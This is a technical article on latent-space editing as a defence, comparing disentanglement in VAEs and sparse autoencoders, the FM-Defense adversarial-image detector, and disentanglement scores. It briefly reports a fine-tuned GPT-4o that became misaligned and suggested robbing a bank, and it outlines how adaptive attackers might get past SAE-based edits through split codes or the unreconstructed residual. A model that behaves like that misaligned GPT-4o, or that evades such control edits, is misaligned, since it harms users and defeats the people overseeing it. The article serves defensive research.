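# How disentanglement affects latent-space feature editing as a defence, and how to measure it

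## What latent-space editing is, and why mixed codes spoil it

Latent-space editing changes a neural network's output by changing the numbers it computes along the way. The network converts an image or a passage of text into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. The space of all such lists is the latent space, and each coordinate of that space is a latent code, or code for short. An edit changes one or more codes, and the rest of the computation uses the new values. The technique is familiar from image generation, where moving through latent space in the right direction makes an unsmiling face smile and, ideally, leaves the hair and background unchanged.

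Defenders use latent-space editing in three ways. They can detect an attack by changing a harmless property of an input and checking whether the model's answer stays the same. They can repair a tampered input by rebuilding it from its codes. They can also remove harmful content or behaviour by suppressing the codes that produce it.

The effect of editing a code depends on what that code represents. A factor is one property of the data that a person would name and that can vary by itself, such as the thickness of a pen stroke or the presence of a cat. Training produces the codes, and in most systems nobody assigns them to factors in advance. Disentanglement is the degree to which each code corresponds to only one factor. When disentanglement is high, an edit should make the intended change to the intended factor (the target effect) with little change to anything else (collateral change).

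### Encoding, editing and decoding an image

*Defending Adversarial Attacks via Semantic Feature Manipulation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) aims to detect adversarial examples, which are images altered too faintly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. In the simplest case, the image is a handwritten digit, such as a 7. An encoder network converts its 784 pixel values into a short list of codes, one of which tracks stroke thickness. The defender changes that code, keeps the others fixed, and passes the list to a decoder network, which draws a 7 with a thicker or thinner stroke. The classifier then labels the new drawing. A genuine 7 is still a 7 at any ordinary thickness, so its label should stay the same. An attacker's perturbation is fitted to one exact image and tends to stop working on a redrawn one, so the label tends to change. After many such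 edits, the defender counts how often the label stayed the same and treats a low count as a sign of attack.

To repair a suspicious image, the defence gives the classifier the decoder's reconstruction instead of the original. The decoder has learned to draw only normal digits, so the reconstruction loses much of the perturbation. Most of the repair comes from encoding and decoding the image, and little comes from deliberately editing the codes.

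To detect an attack, the defender needs a code that controls only thickness. If the code also bent the top bar of the 7 until it resembled a 2, a change of label would not be evidence of an attack.

The encoder and decoder here form a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network trained to compress data into a few random codes and to reconstruct the data from them. For every code, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread in place of a single value. Training draws a value at random from that range, and the decoder rebuilds the input from the values drawn. The quantity that training minimises has two terms:

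loss = reconstruction error + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

In this formula, q(z|x) is the distribution of codes z that the encoder assigns to input x, and p(z) is a fixed reference distribution, usually a standard bell curve for each code. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution departs from the reference. The KL term keeps the codes of all inputs in one compact region, so the decoder can usually still produce a plausible picture after a modest change to a code. But it does not tie each code to a single factor, because a standard bell curve in several dimensions looks the same after a rotation. A code that blends thickness with slant can match the reference as well as a code for thickness alone. Researchers therefore add further training penalties to discourage this mixing.

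### The same procedure inside a language model

A language model has no small bottleneck of this kind. It computes a vector of activations for each token (a word or fragment of a word), and the entries of that vector, called neurons, rarely represent a single factor. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more factors than it has neurons by giving each factor its own combination of neurons.

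Their remedy was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a wide autoencoder trained on another model's activations so that only a few of its codes are active at once. The encoder multiplies the activation vector by a weight matrix and sets weak results to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining code by that code's own vector and sums the results to approximate the original activations. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity in the codes. In the run they examined most closely, Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors to extract 4,096 codes from a layer of 512 neurons. Instead of the few, always active codes of a VAE, the defender has thousands or millions to work with, nearly all of them zero on any given token.

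The edit itself is short enough to write out. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, follow a procedure that encodes an activation vector x, records the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, sets one chosen code to a value α, decodes, and adds the missing part back. Since the decoder is linear, everything except the chosen code cancels:

edited x = x + (α − old value of the code) × decoder vector of the code

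The language model then finishes its computation from the edited activations. An SAE edit moves the activations along a single direction. Without the step that restores what the SAE failed to reconstruct, the edit also makes an unintended change by replacing the original activations with an imperfect copy.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, applied such edits to versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become misaligned in training. After further training only on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The team ranked the 2.1 million codes of an SAE by how much the further training had raised their average activity on 44 test prompts. They tried the top 1,000 as edits and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. They labelled one of the ten a "toxic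 persona". Adding a multiple of its decoder vector at every token made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting a multiple suppressed the malice in the misaligned versions.

They limited the strength of each edit so that at most 10 per cent of responses became incoherent. This limit only roughly controls side effects, since an edited model can respond coherently and still have lost a fact or a skill. As an alternative to editing, the same team restored a misaligned model by training it on only a few hundred benign examples.

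### Mixed codes and split factors

If a code carries several factors, an edit aimed at one also changes others. Bricken and colleagues described such a neuron. A defender who silenced it to stop the model from writing Korean would also disturb how the model handles citations and web requests.

A factor may also be spread over several codes, which researchers call feature splitting, and then editing one of them leaves part of the factor in place. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing width on the same model and tracked which codes responded to base64, a scheme for writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. With 512 codes, a single code responded to base64 strings. With 4,096, three did. One responded mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to strings that decode into ordinary text. With 16,384, there were many more. Suppressing the letters code would leave the others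 active, however pure the letters code might be.

So purity doesn't guarantee completeness, and we can infer little about one from a score for the other. Improving one can even worsen the other. The wider SAEs in that experiment tended to yield more specific codes, which reduces mixing, but they also divided a factor among more codes. A defender can edit all of those codes together, but must find every one and accept the unintended changes that each brings.

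### Reading a code and editing it

Mixing has a less obvious form, which a small calculation brings out. Take inputs with two factors, present in amounts s1 and s2, and an encoder that computes

code 1 = s1

code 2 = 0.5 × s1 + s2

Code 1 rises and falls with s1 and does not vary with s2 at all. A test that compared codes with factors would pass it as pure. But the effect of an edit depends on the decoder, which has to run these equations backwards:

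s1 = code 1

s2 = code 2 − 0.5 × code 1

Raising code 1 by 1 while holding code 2 fixed raises s1, the intended factor, by 1, but also lowers s2 by 0.5. Code 1 depends only on s1, but code 2 depends on both factors, so s2 must fall to keep code 2 constant. Raising code 2 by 1 while holding code 1 fixed changes only s2. The factors that change when a code is edited can therefore differ from the factors that determine its value.

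Neuroscientists met the problem earlier. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish a filter, the weights that best extract a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. In their example, one sensor records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, x1 = s + d, and a second records only the heartbeat, x2 = d. The best filter for s subtracts the second channel from the first, with weights (1, −1), even though the second channel does not contain s. The pattern is (1, 0). Moving the data along the filter would raise s by 2 and lower d by 1, whereas moving it along the pattern would raise only s. They warn that a surgeon who used filter weights to locate a brain function could cut the wrong tissue.

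An encoder consists of filters and a decoder of patterns. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore use an SAE's decoder vectors, not its encoder vectors, to represent factors. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) likewise treats reading and writing as separate operations, either of which may be interpretable without the other.

The distinction has practical consequences in image classifiers. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) added a timestamp to 1 per cent of the melanoma pictures in a skin-lesion dataset, so that classifiers learned to use it as a shortcut to the diagnosis. They then retrained the classifiers with a penalty on using the timestamp's direction in latent space, and compared ways of finding that direction. In the VGG16 network, the timestamp accounted for 62 per cent of the evidence behind the model's decisions before correction. This fell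 to 55 per cent with a filter, taken from a standard linear classifier, and to 26 per cent with a pattern, which here amounts to the difference between the average activations with and without the timestamp. In ResNet-18, it fell only from 30 per cent to 29 with the filter and 28 with the pattern, and the pattern also cut accuracy on clean images from 0.84 to 0.76. Filters remained better at detecting whether the concept was present in a picture, so a defence that both detects and removes a factor may need a different direction for each task.

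Language models show a similar gap, which depends on a code's layer as well as on the algebra above. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 codes from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 in all. They gave each code an input score for how well its associated words matched the tokens that activate it, and an output score for how far amplifying it made the model produce those words. Codes rarely scored high on both. Amplifying a layer 8 code that responds to "primary" had no useful effect on the text at moderate strength, and at high strength the model only repeated "school", as if completing the phrase. A layer 22 code associated with "hair" had an input score of zero, but amplifying it by a suitable amount made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Early layers mostly held codes that respond to the input, while late layers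 mostly held codes that affect the output.

When Arad and colleagues discarded codes with low output scores, the average number of concept words in a generated text rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. That test is somewhat circular, because the score and the outcome both count the same words. AxBench is a more independent test, in which another language model rates the steered text from 0 to 2. The same filtering raised the AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. Prompting the model without steering it scored above 1.07.

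### Separable directions without aligned codes

If mixed codes ruled out clean edits, the case for disentanglement would be closed. They do not, at least in principle. Rotate the two factors by 45 degrees, so that

code 1 = 0.71 × (s1 + s2)

code 2 = 0.71 × (s2 − s1)

where 0.71 stands for 1/√2. Each code now carries both factors in equal strength, and about as badly as two codes can. Editing either one moves both factors. But raising code 1 by 0.71 while lowering code 2 by the same amount raises s1 by exactly 1 and leaves s2 where it was.

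| Encoder | Edit | Change in s1 | Change in s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 reads s1 alone | Raise code 1 by 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Code 1 reads s1 alone | Raise code 2 by 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Code 1 reads s1 alone | Raise code 1 by 1 and code 2 by 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Factors rotated by 45 degrees | Raise code 1 by 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Factors rotated by 45 degrees | Raise code 2 by 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Factors rotated by 45 degrees | Raise code 1 by 0.71 and lower code 2 by 0.71 | 1 | 0 |

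A clean edit requires a direction that changes one factor and leaves the others unchanged. In an aligned code, each coordinate provides such a direction. Without an aligned code, the defender has to find the direction, typically from examples with and without the factor, and so has to know beforehand what to look for. Disentangled codes keep an advantage here because a defender can browse them and find a factor that nobody had thought to label, as the OpenAI team did with its toxic persona.

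Editing along directions has limits too. It cannot recover a factor that the encoder has discarded. If two factors always occur together in the available examples, those examples provide no evidence of how to change one without the other. Under superposition there are more directions than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles, and moving along one also moves the representation along some of the others. The arithmetic above also assumes a linear decoder, but a VAE's image decoder and the language model layers after the edit are nonlinear, so a direction that changes only the intended factor on one input may change other factors on another.

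### What a defence needs beyond an artist's slider

A defence has to run on every input, mostly unattended, with settings fixed beforehand, whereas an artist dragging a "smile" slider can try ten settings and keep the best picture. Published steering results can make a method look better than it would be as a defence, because researchers often tune the strength for each code. Jørgensen and Hansen do so over a range from 100 to 575, arguing that codes differ in the strength they need. Even a well-tuned strength does not guarantee the intended effect on every input. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points to earlier experiments in which the effect of steering varied from prompt to prompt and sometimes ran opposite to the intended direction. In a safety filter, such a reversal could strengthen the behaviour the edit was meant to suppress.

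A defence must also spare harmless inputs, which are usually the great majority. In the two-factor example, suppose that s1 is the harmful factor and the defence sets code 1 to zero on every input. Inputs without s1 already have code 1 at zero and do not change, while inputs with s1 lose it and suffer a shift in s2. Suppose instead that s2 is harmful and the defence sets code 2 to zero. A harmless input with s1 = 1 and s2 = 0 has code 2 at 0.5, so the edit pushes s2 down to −0.5. A defence therefore needs pure reading to protect harmless inputs and pure editing to protect the other content of harmful ones. An edit that adds a fixed amount to every input, as in the GPT-4o experiment, loses the protection of pure reading. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) cites earlier work in which SAE steering improved the targeted safety behaviour but degraded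 unrelated abilities.

How well a defence works also depends on whether the attacker knows about it. An oblivious attacker does not know that the defence exists, while an adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. The digit defence assumes an oblivious attacker, who knows the classifier but not the detector or the repair step. Its central observation, that perturbations break when the stroke thickness changes, is no longer reliable against an adaptive attacker, who can search for a perturbation that survives the change. Inside a language model, an adaptive attacker might look for prompts that produce the harmful behaviour through a split-off code that the defence does not edit. The attacker might also use the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, since the editing procedure adds that part back unchanged. Success against oblivious attackers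 is therefore evidence that an edit can work, but weak evidence that it will keep working once people know about it.

### The claim under test

In the 2020 image defence, Wang and colleagues wrote that "the feasibility of feature manipulation is related to the disentanglement level", and they trained their encoder accordingly. This could mean only that separate codes help, which the two-factor example already makes plausible. A stronger reading is that disentanglement decides whether an edit can work as a defence at all. On that reading, a designer should increase disentanglement first and can judge a system by its disentanglement score.

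Experiments would support the stronger reading if raising disentanglement, with the rest of the system held fixed, reduced collateral change for the same target effect. A working defence that edits along a direction in a latent space whose individual codes are mixed would count against it, as would a set of models in which higher disentanglement scores did not go with cleaner edits. Stronger evidence against it would be a detector that performs as well with a code picked at random as with one chosen for its meaning, because the defence would then work for some reason other than the one its designers gave.

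## Detecting adversarial images by varying their features: FM-Defense

The claim about feasibility comes from FM-Defense (FM for feature manipulation), the system that redraws a handwritten 7 with a thicker or thinner stroke. It has a detector and a purifier, which rebuilds some of the images the detector flags. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and celebrity faces (CelebA).

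FM-Defense is no longer current. Researchers still build detectors on VAEs, but they use other signals. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) measures how far an input's codes have shifted from normal ones and how badly the decoder reconstructs the input. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) doesn't use learned VAE codes. It compares an image with a dictionary of captions, using a model that places images and text in one latent space. FM-Defense still matters here because its results allow a partial check of the claim.

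### From an image to a resistance vector

The team first trained an autoencoder, the combo-VAE, on 20,000 clean images from each dataset. Its loss combines the two usual VAE terms with a penalty on total correlation, which measures how strongly the codes depend on one another. The digit version has 20 codes. The team then looked for codes that seemed to control inessential features, such as thickness, and used clean images to find each code's normal range of values.

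For a new image, the detector varies the selected codes one at a time, drawing 100 new values for each from that code's normal range. It starts near the original value and gradually widens the search, to avoid combinations that the decoder would turn into unnatural pictures. Each new value gives one variant of the image, which the classifier then labels.

The share of unchanged labels is the image's resistance for that code:

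resistance for code i = (variants that keep the original label) / 100

These shares, one per code, form the image's resistance vector. The detector compares each entry with a threshold, which the team set on 2,000 further clean images so that at most 0.1 per cent of them fell below it. The team used no adversarial examples to set the thresholds, so the detector is not tuned to any particular attack.

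Suppose a defender uses three codes, and the classifier labels a clean 7 correctly but mislabels an attacked copy as a 3. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| Code varied | Clean 7: variants still labelled 7 | Attacked 7: variants still labelled 3 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness | 98 | 15 | 0.90 |
| Slant | 96 | 30 | 0.88 |
| Width | 99 | 22 | 0.92 |

The clean image has the resistance vector (0.98, 0.96, 0.99) and clears every threshold. The attacked image has (0.15, 0.30, 0.22) and falls below all three. The classifier probably labels most of the attacked image's variants as 7s again.

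### How a mixed code weakens the detector

Now suppose that the thickness code also turns the 7 into a 2, as in the earlier example, in 40 of the 100 variants. The clean 7's resistance for that code then drops from 0.98 to about 0.60. Other clean digits will lose resistance in the same way, and the defender has to lower the threshold, perhaps from 0.90 to 0.50, to avoid rejecting them. The attacked 7 is still rejected at 0.15. But the defence now accepts an attacked image with a resistance of 0.70, which it would have rejected with the pure code.

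Only some kinds of mixing do this damage. A code that blends thickness with slant is poorly disentangled, but varying it within ordinary limits does not turn a 7 into a 2, so clean images keep their labels and the threshold can stay high. The detector therefore needs codes that are free of class information (which digit the image shows), but each code can mix several other factors. The total correlation penalty does not guarantee such codes, because codes can be independent of one another while one of them still carries part of the digit's identity.

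The size of the edit also affects detection. Four of the FM-Defense researchers also worked on a successor, VASA-Defense, which moves images along a labelled direction such as smiling. In *Adversarial Detection by Latent Style Transformations*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020) found that larger moves changed the labels of both clean and attacked images and made detection less accurate. Even a code that changed only stroke thickness could cause this problem, since a thick enough stroke fills in the loop of a 6.

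### The purifier and its class-specific codes

A flagged image goes to the purifier if its resistance vector is close enough to the thresholds. The team calls such images salvageable and considers the rest too far from normal data to repair. The purifier encodes and decodes the image without deliberately editing it.

The detector's codes describe features that digits of every class share, such as thickness, but lose some of what distinguishes a 7 from a 2. A decoder working from these codes alone may therefore draw the wrong digit, so FM-Defense adds a second group of codes for class-specific features. A separate network, trained on labelled clean images, computes this second group and learns a mean and a spread for each class. The decoder combines both groups, for example one way of writing a 7 with a certain thickness and slant.

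This makes the separate network in effect a second classifier. When an attack fools the main classifier, the second network may still recognise the 7 and lead the decoder to redraw it, because an oblivious attacker has had no reason to fool that network as well. The team credits the second network with much better reconstructions of attacked digits than FactorVAE's, an earlier autoencoder that also uses the total correlation penalty. Some of the repair may therefore come from using two classifiers, with little contribution from separating thickness from slant.

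### What the headline figures measure

The complete system scored almost perfectly against three standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel in a single step, while DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) search for very small changes that alter the label.

| Attack | Digits, no defence (%) | Digits, FM-Defense (%) | Faces, no defence (%) | Faces, FM-Defense (%) |
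|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21.2 | 99.8 | 7.6 | 99.9 |
| DeepFool | 9.1 | 99.7 | 2.1 | 99.8 |
| CW | 0 | 98.78 | 0 | 98.9 |

The cost on clean digits was small, with accuracy falling from 99.4 to 98.3 per cent.

On digits, the detector was much weaker by itself. With one threshold for all codes, the best balance came at 30 unchanged labels out of 100, which caught 85 to 93 per cent of attacks but passed only 75 per cent of clean digits, for an overall accuracy of nearly 80 per cent. Raising the threshold to 85 caught 99.9 per cent of CW attacks but passed only 13 per cent of clean digits. Separate thresholds for each code worked better than a shared one. However, the description of those thresholds is inconsistent, because the team reports more false alarms as the required pass rate for clean images rises, when by their definition there should be fewer.

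The purifier closes most of the gap, but this result depends on how the team counts successes. They define final accuracy as true positives, plus true negatives, plus the share of salvageable images that regain their correct label. Taken literally, this sum can exceed 100 per cent, because the last term is a fraction of a different group. On a workable reading, the system succeeds when it flags an attack, passes a clean image, or flags a clean image by mistake but restores its label.

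On that reading, with the threshold at 85 and the team's test sets of 5,000 clean and 5,000 attacked digits, the detector flags 4,995 attacks and passes 650 clean digits, so it is right about 5,645 images, or 56 per cent. If the purifier then restores 98 per cent of the 4,350 clean digits flagged by mistake, another 4,263 count as successes and the score rises to 99 per cent. The team reports the same final accuracy on digits when the purifier handles every salvageable image. They conclude that a defender can set a high threshold without worrying about false alarms, though in practice this sends most clean images through the purifier.

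The figures in the table may also count detected attacks as correct answers. The team labels them classification accuracy, but under all three attacks the defended digit score is higher than the 98.3 per cent that the same system achieves on clean digits. The face scores all exceed 98 per cent, although the face classifier reaches only 94.7 per cent on clean images. Alternatively, the table may cover only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

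The comparison with rival defences also deserves little weight. For the CW attack on digits, the FM-Defense paper lists 19.6 per cent for MagNet, 80.1 for Defense-GAN and 90.8 for FBGAN, three earlier systems that also reconstruct images. Wang and colleagues' evaluation of VASA-Defense lists the same figures for every attack, on both digits and faces, apart from dropped decimals. But that evaluation used a different face dataset, and its undefended classifiers scored 91.2 per cent under FGSM on digits, compared with 21.2 in the earlier FM-Defense evaluation. Separate measurements under such different conditions would be very unlikely to give identical results.

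### How much the disentangled codes contributed

The team reports no disentanglement score for the combo-VAE, so nobody can relate the detector's accuracy to how well the codes separate factors. The digit results provide some indirect evidence, which is unfavourable. At a threshold of 85, the detector rejected 87 per cent of clean digits, each of which must have changed label in more than 15 of 100 variants for at least one code. Even at a threshold of 5, it rejected 19 per cent. For each of these, at least one code left fewer than five of the 100 variants with the original label.

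Codes that controlled only thickness or slant within normal limits should not do this. Some of the 20 codes probably carried class information despite the independence penalty. Poor reconstruction is another possible cause, especially for digits whose label changed in nearly every variant, because the classifier may have misclassified the decoder's output before any edit. Detection accuracy also depended on which codes the team selected. All this fits the weaker version of the claim, that a mixed code makes a worse detector.

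The face experiment is harder to reconcile with the stronger version. The autoencoder produced 256 feature maps, each a 64 by 64 grid of numbers, and the team treated each map as one factor. They trained it without the total correlation penalty, which is meant to disentangle the factors, and picked a single map at random. They still detected about 100 per cent of attacks, a better result than they got with the carefully prepared digit codes. Clean faces kept their label in up to 100 per cent of variants and attacked faces in fewer than 80 per cent, so a threshold of 90 per cent separated them without a false alarm.

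This is close to the result that would most weaken the stronger reading, but the comparison is not controlled. Faces and digits differ in many ways, and the team reports no matching result for a face map chosen for its meaning. With 256 maps, changing one within its normal range may be too small an edit to alter a person's identity.

A simpler explanation for the detector's success is that encoding and decoding already remove the perturbation. The attacked image would then change label whichever code the detector varied, and the edit would add little. The purifier's results support this, since it restored the correct label to nearly 90 per cent or more of the salvageable attacked digits with no edit, though the class-specific codes helped. In VASA-Defense, Wang and colleagues also show attacked faces whose edited copies all return to the correct label, and they attribute the recovery to reconstruction.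 Running the detector on unedited reconstructions would show how much the edits contribute.

Other researchers have directly compared disentanglement with robustness to attacks on the autoencoder itself. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019) plots a standard disentanglement score against resistance to attack for VAEs trained on faces and chairs with penalties of different strengths, and the plot shows no simple relationship. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) reports that a stronger disentangling penalty made such models more vulnerable to changes in their codes, although earlier researchers had found them less vulnerable to changes in the input. Neither result tests FM-Defense directly, because it protects a separate classifier, but they make it unsafe to assume that a more disentangled autoencoder is more robust.

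### Separating two blocks of information

If the detector needs only to keep class information apart from everything else, a designer can train for that separation and ignore the individual codes. Yang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Class-Disentanglement and Applications in Adversarial Detection and Defense*, took this route at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. They split an image x into two images that add up to the original:

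x = G(x) + R(x)

G(x) is a VAE's reconstruction of x, and R(x) is whatever the reconstruction leaves out. Training minimises

VAE loss for G(x) + γ × classification loss for R(x)

Training pushes the VAE to capture as much of the picture as it can, but also pushes class information to stay in R(x), the classifier's only input. As a result, the VAE captures background, lighting and general appearance, while R(x) keeps details such as a dog's ears and nose. The weight γ controls how strongly training favours the classifier.

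The perturbations lay mostly in R(x), so the team ran existing detectors on R(x) instead of the full image. One such detector measures how far an image's activations lie from those of clean images. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, its true negative rate against a common iterative attack rose from 77 to 99 per cent, at a true positive rate of 95 per cent. To recover the correct labels of attacked images, the team trained a classifier on G(x), which the attack had hardly changed. It labelled 77 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas the ordinary classifier labelled none, but accuracy on clean images dropped from 96 to 87 per cent. The attacker in that test knew the ordinary classifier but not the VAE.

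The repair works only because the separation is incomplete. If G(x) contained no class information, no classifier could label it. A classifier trained on G(x) still reached 75 per cent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images when γ was high enough to push most class information into R(x). Yang and colleagues also varied γ over several orders of magnitude and found that detection and repair did not improve steadily as γ rose or fell. They suggest that a higher γ moves both the perturbation and class information into R(x), and that the perturbation makes detection easier while the class information adds noise. γ is a training weight and does not measure disentanglement, but varying it is closer to a controlled test than anything in FM-Defense. The results showed a trade-off rather than the steady gains that the strong claim would predict.

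*Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives more support to separating blocks. It compares models that divide their representation into a part for the causes of the label and a part for confounding signals. The less correlated the two parts were, the more robust the model was to attack (r = 0.820, p = 0.001). If the p-value comes from the usual test, the correlation is based on only about a dozen data points. The models may also have differed in other ways that affected robustness.

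### Attackers who know the detector

The team tested FM-Defense only against oblivious attackers, who do not know about the defence, and acknowledged that the results might only mean the attacks were too weak. For attackers who learn how the defence works, they proposed training many autoencoders and choosing one at random for each session or image, but they did not test this. *Learning to Disentangle Robust and Vulnerable Features for Adversarial Detection* (2019) had already reported stronger tests. Its detector separates features into two blocks, and its evaluation includes attacks adapted to bypass that detector.

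The premise that ordinary feature changes don't alter the label can also fail. In *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) showed that changing one code in a similar autoencoder can make a classifier mislabel a clean digit, even with an extra penalty to keep class information out of the codes. A clean image can therefore have low resistance because the classifier is brittle, even if the code is free of class information. In *SSCD*, Nguyen, Thaker and colleagues address this kind of attack, which changes a meaningful but irrelevant part of a picture, for example by adding snow to a photograph of a dog. They aim to make the classifier itself rely only on concepts relevant to its task.

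VASA-Defense comes closest to an adaptive test of FM-Defense's method. It uses a more powerful image generator and finds its editing direction from labelled examples, so it does not depend on a single code having a clear meaning. Wang and colleagues report that, against oblivious CW attacks, it detected 99.6 per cent of attacked digits and 92 per cent of attacked faces while passing more than 99 per cent of clean images. That is far better than FM-Defense's digit detector, but the two methods differ in generator, editing directions and edit size, so it is unclear which difference caused the improvement.

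They then tested attackers who knew both the classifier and the detector. Detection stayed above 98 per cent on digits, with false alarms below 10 per cent. On faces it fell to a little over 80 per cent, with false alarms below 20 per cent. For these tests the team trained the detector on adversarial examples, including some designed to evade it, so the results do not show that a simple threshold set on clean images would work against such attackers. In another test on faces, attackers who optimised their perturbation to survive the detector's random edits succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 99 per cent against an undefended model.

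Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to randomness and partly to a generator that makes it hard for the attacker to compute which pixel changes would help. Defences that rely on hiding such information have often failed once attackers learned to approximate it. The designers also ran these tests themselves. Class-disentanglement, too, became less effective when attackers had full access. After Yang and colleagues retrained their system on attacks against all its parts, it averaged 51.4 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against kinds of attack it had not been trained on, about one point more than the best rival they tested.

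## Scoring disentanglement when the true factors are known

A disentanglement score compares a model's codes with a record of the true factors. No complete record exists for handwritten digits or photographs of faces, so researchers compute the scores on synthetic pictures, which a program draws from stored settings. Two of the most common datasets are dSprites and 3D Shapes.

dSprites contains 737,280 black-and-white images of a single shape. Jain, Varshney and colleagues (2026), in *DECAFS*, list its five factors: shape (square, heart or oval), size (6 values), rotation (40 values), and horizontal and vertical position (32 values each). Every combination appears exactly once, which is why 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 gives the total. 3D Shapes contains 480,000 colour images of an object in a room. Its six factors are the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation.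 The autoencoders usually train on the images alone, and researchers use the recorded factors only for scoring.

*Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review, sorts the scores into three families. The first involves holding a factor fixed and observing the codes, the second involves training a model to predict the factors from the codes, and the third involves measuring the information that codes and factors share. The review calls the first family "intervention-based", but the researcher intervenes on the images and never edits a code.

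### Holding one factor fixed

The beta-VAE score takes its name from a VAE that gives extra weight to the KL term. An early version, in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), used two images that differed in a single factor. A linear classifier had to name that factor from the change in the codes, scaled so that the largest change was 1:

z_diff = |z_start − z_end| / max |z_start − z_end|

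The later version reverses the set-up. The researcher picks a factor, say size, and draws many pairs of images that share the same size and differ at random in everything else. The classifier receives the average absolute difference in each code and has to name the factor that stayed fixed:

d = average over pairs of |z(image a) − z(image b)|

beta-VAE score = share of tests in which the classifier names the fixed factor from d

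If one code carries only size, its entry in d is zero whenever size is fixed, so the classifier can easily identify size as the fixed factor. But a model can also get a perfect score when it has disentangled all the factors except one, as the survey *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) points out. Suppose that four of the five dSprites factors have codes of their own. When all four codes vary, the classifier can identify the fifth factor as the fixed one by elimination.

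*Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), by Kim and Mnih, replaces the linear classifier with a vote. The researcher fixes one factor, encodes a batch of images in which the others vary, and divides each code by its usual standard deviation. The code that then varies least receives a vote for the fixed factor. After many batches, the votes form a table:

V(i, j) = number of batches with factor j fixed in which code i varied least

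Each code stands for the factor with the most votes in its row. The FactorVAE score is the share of fresh batches in which the least variable code stands for the factor the researcher fixed. *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018) uses 800 batches of 200 images for the votes and another 800 batches for the test.

The vote prevents the classifier from working by elimination, but it doesn't detect feature splitting. If two codes both carry size, both collect votes for size and the score stays perfect. It can also overlook substantial mixing. Take two independent factors with the same spread and rotate them by 30 degrees:

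code 1 = 0.87 × s1 + 0.5 × s2

code 2 = −0.5 × s1 + 0.87 × s2

With s1 fixed, code 1 keeps a quarter of its variance and code 2 keeps three quarters, so code 1 varies less. With s2 fixed, code 2 varies less. Both the FactorVAE score and the beta-VAE score are therefore 1. But raising code 1 by 1 raises s1 by 0.87 and s2 by 0.5, so the unintended change in s2 is more than half the intended change in s1. The scores depend on which factor affects a code most and very little on how much the others affect it. The votes would become random only near 45 degrees, where both factors affect each code about equally.

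### The gap between the best code and the next

The mutual information gap (MIG) scores each factor rather than each code. Mutual information, I, measures how many bits a code's value reveals about a factor. A factor's entropy, H, is the number of bits needed to specify its value. dSprites has six sizes, so the entropy of size is log2(6), or about 2.58 bits.

MIG = average over factors of [I(best code; factor) − I(second-best code; factor)] / H(factor)

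MIG detects when a factor is split across codes. If the best code carries 2.0 bits about size and the next carries 0.5, size contributes (2.0 − 0.5) / 2.58 = 0.58. If two codes each carry all 2.58 bits, size contributes 0, even if neither code carries anything else.

MIG can fail to detect that a code mixes factors. Suppose one code has 18 levels, one for each combination of three shapes and six sizes. Shape and size each get a MIG of 1 if this code fully determines both and no other code carries information about either. Yet moving the code through its range changes both shape and size. More ordinary mixing, such as the 30-degree rotation, lowers MIG because it also spreads each factor over two codes.

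Separated attribute predictability (SAP) follows the same plan but measures how well each code predicts a factor by itself:

SAP = average over factors of [accuracy of the best code − accuracy of the second-best code]

Accuracy here means the share of variance that a linear regression explains for a numerical factor, and classification accuracy for a categorical factor such as shape. If the best code has an accuracy of 0.9 and the second-best 0.6, the factor scores the difference, 0.3. Using linear regression is another weakness, because a code that follows a factor closely along a curve can still get a low accuracy.

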